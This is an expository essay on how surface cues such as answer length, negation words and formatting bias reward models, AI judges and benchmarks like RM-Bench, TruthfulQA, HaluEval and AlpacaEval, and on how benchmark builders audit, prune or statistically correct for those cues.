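BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but their strengths are opposite. BTRM does far better when the right answer is the elaborate one, and SOLAR does better when it is the plain one.

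Even so, recent papers often give only averages. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports RM-Bench accuracy by subject, averaged over the difficulty levels. *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces an AI judge, gives a single RM-Bench score in its main comparison, 91.5% for the version based on Qwen3.5-27B. An average of 65% would allow a hard accuracy of zero, but one as high as 91.5% limits how large the gap can be. Even if the judge got every easy and normal comparison right, its hard accuracy would have to be at least 74.5%.

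### A length rule run backwards

SOLAR's 69.4% was the highest hard accuracy among the 20 models with the best averages in 2024, but it isn't good evidence that SOLAR ignores style. The right answer in the hard comparisons is always the plainer one, so a rule that picks the plainest answer would score 100% on them without judging content. A ranker that favours short, plain answers gains some hard accuracy in the same way but loses easy accuracy, so the two figures have to be reported together.

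Wang and colleagues produced this effect in a controlled way. They had trained a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on about 74,500 preference pairs, and it strongly favoured elaborate answers. Their method, patterning, estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. It then calculates weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and the researchers use them to retrain the model.

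The weights tended to be lower for pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer. To find out whether length alone would do the job, the researchers built a control that ignores everything else. Let $\zeta_j$ be the number of standard deviations by which the length gap in pair $j$ (words in the chosen answer minus words in the rejected one) exceeds the average gap. With the published mean and spread of the patterning weights, the control's weight for the pair is roughly

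$$\rho_j = 0.97 - 2.5\,\zeta_j$$

This applies to pairs with $\zeta_j$ between −1 and 1, and all others keep a weight of 1. A pair at $\zeta_j = -1$ gets a weight of about 3.4, and one at $\zeta_j = 1$ gets about −1.5. In patterning, a negative weight means training on the pair with its labels swapped. If the control did the same, it trained the model to prefer the rejected answer in many of the pairs where the chosen answer was longer.

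| Weights in training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |

The length-only model gained 30 points on the hard comparisons, enough to beat SOLAR. But it became slightly worse at picking the correct response when the styles matched, and its accuracy on the easy comparisons fell below chance because its bias had reversed. These figures come from a single training run, and Wang and colleagues point out that they set the control's strength to match patterning instead of tuning it. A weaker correction for length might have worked better.

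Patterning itself had a milder version of the same problem. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, averaged over five runs, but the change differed greatly between subjects:

| Subject | Easy / hard before | Easy / hard after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5% / 29.9% | 65.5% / 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% / 29.1% | 73.2% / 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% / 21.4% | 77.3% / 35.2% |
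| Harmful requests | 99.1% / 96.9% | 92.8% / 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% / 74.9% | 52.2% / 89.1% |

The lean disappeared for general knowledge, stayed the same for code, and reversed for harmless requests, where the right answer is a helpful reply and the wrong answer is a refusal. A small overall gap can therefore hide opposite leans in different subjects, much as a length rule's overall score can hide opposite cues. The researchers traced most of the damage on harmless requests to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful reply beat a short refusal. When they reset those pairs' weights to 1, easy accuracy on these requests recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%.

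### Changing one feature of an answer

RM-Bench always compares a right answer with a wrong one. Fein and colleagues changed only the right one. For school mathematics problems, the wrong solutions averaged about 184 words and the right ones about 171, and they had a language model pad the right ones to about 477 words. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would prefer the right solution equally often with or without the padding.

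| Reward model | Right solution at normal length | Right solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model's accuracy was near chance until the right solution became longer. The four newer ones gave padded solutions lower scores, and Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the usual length bias from training data had gone too far. Padding can also introduce mistakes, which would justify lower scores. But when the researchers removed the direction for length from the activations of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on padded solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, so length probably explains most of that model's drop.

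On RM-Bench, the same Qwen3-8B model shows the opposite length preference, scoring 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones. The two tests cover different subjects, and RM-Bench's longer answers add information as well as words. A ranker can therefore favour long answers on one test and penalise them on another, so a length-bias figure from one test may not apply to another.

A test can also remove correctness from the comparison. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as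 large as 0.14, so the two negative scores may well be due to chance. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges that favoured padding could also detect when the extra text was needed.

Another option is to make the answers nearly equal in length and see how much of the preference for longer ones remains. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries, up to 100 times per article, to bring them within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer one won about 57%, and winners were about one word longer than losers on average. Rewriting also changes content, so length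 may not account for the whole drop.

### Counterfactual pairs and human choices

All these tests need a standard for how much the feature should affect a ranker's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used people's choices as the standard. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, because rewriting can change an answer in ways unrelated to the feature. Such a pair is called counterfactual because it shows what the same answer would look like with more or less of one feature.

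Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority choice. They then tested four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of all cases, including 60.1% for length and 89.5% for list formatting. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, but this isn't their worst fault, because people also tended to like lists and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The figure for length is less certain, since with 100 questions it is only about two standard errors above 50%. Some of the 39.4% disagreement rate is also ordinary noise in the choices. If people split evenly on a set of pairs and a model's choices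 had no relation to theirs, the two would disagree 50% of the time whatever the model preferred.

Keeping the content fixed while changing the length is also hard. In the paper's length example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also mentions a stress hormone and recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day. A reader could prefer the long answer for that extra information, which is why the human choices matter.

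### From the data to the ranker

On these pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. So on average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the model tended to choose answers with more of them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

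The reward models had learned from data in which some of these features weakly predicted the annotators' choices. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one answer had list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn a small imbalance like this into a much stronger bias, as Singhal and colleagues found with length on WebGPT.

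The strength of a cue in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranker relies on it. Only the ranker's choices can show that. For an AI judge, those choices are its verdicts, since its explanations can leave out what influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older judges pairs of answers with invented dates, one from 1950 and one from 2025, and then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of its explanations.

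## Can a benchmark be repaired after a surface rule does well on it?

Builders who find that a surface rule does well on their benchmark can rewrite the items, delete the worst ones, or keep every item and adjust the scores. All three can weaken a known cue, but each has drawbacks. Researchers have tried the first two on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and they needed the second repair because the first had missed a cue.

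### A decision tree that never sees the question

TruthfulQA (2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular belief. It was designed for models to answer in their own words. Each question has several right and wrong reference answers to help with grading, and many of these are paraphrases of one another. The multiple-choice version reuses these answers, with one right option and usually four or five wrong ones.

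In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, showed how much the paraphrases give away about the correct answer. He applied two tricks to 256 of the questions. One question asks whether water can turn into wine. One option is a plain "no", and the other three are "yes" because miracles allow it, "yes" because Jesus did it, and "yes" with no reason given.

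The first trick removes any option that implies another. If miracles can turn water into wine, then the plain "yes" is also true. Only one option can be right, so the miracle option must be wrong. The Jesus option is wrong for the same reason, which leaves the plain "yes" and the plain "no". The second trick picks the odd one out, which here is the "no". The decision tree counts how many options each trick leaves and guesses from the smaller set. Here that set contains only the "no", which is the right answer.

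| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60% |
| Odd one out | 73% |
| Both tricks, applied by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |
| Both tricks, in theory | 79.6% |

The 79.6% is the score someone would get by applying both tricks perfectly, though TurnTrout notes that it may be slightly too high because of a logical slip in his labelling. The 66.6% was measured in a version where Gemini saw the options but not the question. Applying the tricks requires understanding the options, so they aren't strictly surface rules. But they don't require knowing whether water can turn into wine, which is the kind of knowledge TruthfulQA was supposed to test.

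### The two-option version

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) replied with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question, so there is no odd one out. They chose each wrong option by hand so that it stated the relevant misconception and, "where possible", resembled the right answer in format and length.

They also ran a range of models on both versions. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, and nearly every model did better with two options. They argue that if the extra options had been giving away the answer, capable models should have done better with more options. They conclude that models had not exploited the flaw much and that past scores are probably valid, but they recommend the new version in case future models do exploit it.

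The correlation is good evidence that switching versions hardly changes how those models compare, but it can't show that either version measures truthfulness, because a cue present in both would not lower the correlation.

The higher scores on the new version are weaker evidence against use of the tricks than they seem, because guessing is right 50% of the time with its two options but only 22% of the time on the old version, which had more. A model that knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 53% on the old version and 70% on the new one. If the tricks doubled its success rate on the questions it didn't know, it would still score only 67% on the old version. So the comparison rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use.

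A few months later, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the two-option items to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the other half. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, so the score doesn't measure how much the style of the answers gives away. For example, one wrong answer in TruthfulQA says that you grow watermelons in your stomach, and a model that knows this is false can reject it without the question.

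### Six features and the word "no"

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, got around this problem by using features that contain no knowledge of the world. For each answer in the 790 two-option pairs, a program computes six numbers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
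- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

A logistic regression classified each answer separately as true or false. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and kept both answers to a question in the same fold. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their main measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Let $s^+_i$ be the classifier's score for the $i$-th true answer and $s^-_j$ its score for the $j$-th false one, with $n$ answers of each kind. Then

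$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[s^+_i > s^-_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s^+_i = s^-_j]\right)$$

The AUC is the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It works like pairwise accuracy, except that it compares each true answer with the false answers to every question. It is harder to inflate than accuracy when one label is more common. On OpenBookQA, where three out of four options are wrong, the same method reaches 75% accuracy but an AUC of 0.542. Calling every option wrong would also give 75% accuracy. On TruthfulQA the AUC is 0.715.

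Most of that comes from negation. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. Three words account for most of the cue:

| Word | True answers with it | False answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |

Based on these counts, a rule that picks whichever answer contains "no", with half credit when both or neither do, would score 59%. Length is much better balanced, with true answers averaging 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. So the first repair had largely succeeded on length, and an evaluator who checked only length would have found little wrong.

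Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often appropriate for a question about a myth. For example, "nothing" is a good answer when someone asks what happens if you break a mirror. To that extent, negation is part of the task, just as string matching is when an instruction quotes a link's text. But a model that rejected every claim would also do well on these items, so a high score doesn't show that a model can separate false claims from true ones.

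### How the pruning works

Their repair, called Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the cue. Let $\Delta_{if}$ be the difference in feature $f$ between the true and the false answer of pair $i$, in standard deviations. Let $\bar\Delta_f$ be the average of these differences over all remaining pairs, and $\beta_f$ the weight that the classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

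$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{if}|\;\mathbb{1}[\Delta_{if}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the cue points the same way in the pair as in the benchmark as a whole, and 0 otherwise. True answers usually have more negations, so negation raises a pair's score when the true answer has more of them than the false one. When the false answer has more, the pair helps to cancel the cue, so negation adds nothing to its score.

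The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recomputes every score and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it deleted 403 pairs and restored 89, which left 476 of the 790.

Refitting after each deletion matters. When the researchers scored the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

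On the remaining pairs, called TruthfulQA-476, the classifier is right 52.2% of the time and the AUC is 0.528, which is barely distinguishable from chance. These figures probably make the repair look better than it is, because the algorithm chose the pairs to make this AUC low. A fair test would need new questions written in the same way as the old ones, and there aren't any.

The researchers also tried an older method, AFLite, which deletes the pairs that classifiers most easily predict from a language model's numerical representation of the text. With the same number of pairs left, AFLite's AUC on the six features was 0.603. That comparison favours Audit-Prune, since only Audit-Prune targets those six features. Repeating the test by Chandak and colleagues on both pruned sets would be more informative, because it would show how far below 83% each one falls.

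### Did the ranking of models change?

Fourteen open models kept roughly the same order after pruning. The rank correlation between their scores on all 790 pairs and on the remaining 476 was 0.915. For 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 in about 8% of cases. Pruning may have disturbed the ranking slightly more than random deletion would, but the difference could be due to chance.

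It's unclear whether a high or a low correlation would have been the better result. If some models had been gaining more from negation than others, a successful repair should change their order, as Namjoo and colleagues point out. A high correlation could mean that no model relied on the cue or that all of them relied on it about equally. Some agreement is guaranteed because the 476 pairs are part of the 790. The fourteen models range from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

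### A test with the cues reversed

The researchers also had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the cues favor the false answer. The true answer is a short, plain statement, while the false one is longer, opens with a negation and includes a hedge. In one pair, the true answer is that healthy organs remove toxins without a special diet, and the false one begins with the claim that nothing cleanses toxins like fresh juice.

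They then trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, each using the internal representations of a different language model. Each classifier had three versions, trained on all 790 pairs, on random sets of 476 pairs, or on the pruned set of 476. The table gives accuracy on the reversed pairs for six of the nine, and then for the classifier that uses only the six features.

| Representations from | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Pruned 476 |
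|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first five improved significantly with the pruned data, and the other four changed little. Deleting pairs at random brought no such gain, so the improvement depended on which pairs the algorithm removed. The low scores in the first column also show that the cue does harm. A classifier trained on the full benchmark to detect truth from Llama's representations was wrong on nearly three quarters of the reversed pairs.

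This is mainly evidence about training, though. It shows that developers who train on TruthfulQA should prefer the pruned set, but not that language models that were only tested on it had been using negation to choose their answers.

The last row shows that the pruned set still contains some of the cue, because the six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong even when trained on that set. Even a slight preference decides a comparison between two answers, so the remaining cue must still favor the same kind of answer as before. Some of the reversed answers are also oddly worded, which may have made them harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. An AI check flagged 40 of the 131 false answers because the rewriting had changed their meaning, but the researchers kept them after confirming that each was still false.

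A second set of 131 pairs, on neutral factual questions, was meant to check that pruning did no harm. The nine classifiers scored between 48% and 67% on this set after training on the pruned data, not significantly different from their scores after training on the full data. But the six-feature classifier scored 67.9%, higher than any of the nine. The control set evidently has a surface cue of its own, so scores on it don't show whether the classifiers recognise truth.

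### What the deleted items were about

Losing two fifths of the pairs makes the standard error of a score about 29% larger. For a score near 50%, it rises from 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

The change in subject matter may be more serious. The pruning is uneven, although the paper describes it as broad and all 37 categories keep at least one pair. Only 1 of 10 politics questions survives, along with 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, while all 9 "subjective" questions and all 11 about mistaken locations remain. Superstitions belong in a test of popular false beliefs, but the correct answers to questions about them tend to be denials, which the algorithm removes. The pruned benchmark therefore rewards a reflexive "no" less, but a smaller share of its questions concern beliefs to which "no" is the right reply.

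Adding new pairs could solve both problems. For each question whose true answer denies a surprising claim, a builder could add one where the surprising claim is true and the denial is false. This takes more work than pruning because someone has to check the new answers.

Pruning also removes only the cues that the audit measures, and it can leave others stronger. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short passage. Its cleaned version, GoldenSwag, was harder than the original for models given only the endings. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the endings alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original.

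### A benchmark that pruning can't save

The same six features separate right from wrong answers far better in the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They reach an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4%. The AUC drops to 0.544 without the length-related features, so length accounts for nearly all of the separation.

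The cause is how the wrong answers were made. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions with short right answers from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT write a false answer to each. Their instructions allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. In one of their examples, the right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", and the false one, "U.S. Highway 70", are the same length. But the right answers average 2.3 words, so five extra words would triple their length, and ChatGPT's false answers average 11.2 words.

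According to TurnTrout, calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination gives 93.3% accuracy. In the original tests, ChatGPT scored 62.6% and Claude 2 scored 69.8%, so neither can have been using length correctly. They saw one answer at a time and could not have known the cutoff. A detector trained on HaluEval would quickly learn it. HaluBench has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from this part of HaluEval. On those items, length gives an AUC of 0.971.

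Deleting pairs to balance the lengths would work poorly here, because the right answer is longer in hardly any pairs, so few could be kept. It would be better to generate new false answers and reject any whose length doesn't match the right answer's, or to rewrite the right answers as full sentences.

### Adjusting the scores instead

The third method keeps every item and estimates what the scores would be without the cue. The best-known example is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

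To calculate it, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For chatbot $m$, reference model $b$ and instruction $x$, the probability that the chatbot wins is

$$\text{logistic}\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh(d/\sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigr)$$

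where $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $d$ is the chatbot's answer length minus the reference's, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The first term measures how good the chatbot is overall, and the third allows for instructions that are harder or easier for it. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a fairly long one.

To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the reference model but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.5. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, which raises the chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to 59%.

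The correction made it much harder to exploit the benchmark by changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones. The corrected win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

Removing length from the judge's verdicts also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to the human one. Dubois and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 chatbots with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be luck. Human voters also prefer longer answers, so their votes aren't a neutral standard. But if the improvement is real, the judge must have given length more weight than the voters did.

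### When the regression goes wrong

The regression estimates the effect of length from the chatbot's own answers, which must include some longer than the reference and some shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. One chatbot in that study wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it was trained from, and its corrected score may be unreliable.

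A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference answer and about as long. Nearly all the losses then came from short answers, so the regression attributed them to length. The corrected win rate was 25.9%, while the raw one was 3.7%. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since answers of different lengths also differ in content.

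A similar correction for human votes, called style control, covers formatting as well as length. Arena's leaderboard has used it by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent tested the approach on 127,092 votes from compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places.

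The size of such a correction depends on which other features the regression includes. When bold text was the only feature, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure was 19% with the other formatting features included and 11% with all features included. Like pruning, this method corrects only for features someone has thought to measure, and the effects of features that occur together are hard to separate.

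Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. This doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval result, because Dubois and colleagues were correcting an AI judge meant to imitate people and could check it against people's votes. A correction to the votes themselves can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how people would have voted if they had ignored presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right for any benchmark where the cue may be part of what makes a response good.

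### Reweighting the pairs

AlpacaEval's correction applies to the chatbots that write the answers. For a benchmark that tests rankers, a simpler adjustment is to measure accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter answer is better, then average the two accuracies. "Pick the longest" scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it averages 50% whatever the share of pairs in each group.

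This can change a comparison considerably. With it, the ordinary Gemma reward model described earlier scores 64.3% and the one trained against length bias scores 67.8%, so the second model's lead grows from 0.9 points to 3.5.

Reweighting can give pairs where the longer answer is right the same total weight as pairs where the shorter answer is right. This keeps every pair, but the smaller group gets half the weight. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the longer answer is right in only 6.5% of pairs. In a set of 400 pairs with that split, 26 pairs would count as much as the other 374, and the standard error for a ranker near 50% would double from 2.5 points to about 5. Those 26 pairs may also be unusual in other ways, so a benchmark builder who can write more of them should do so before relying on the weights.
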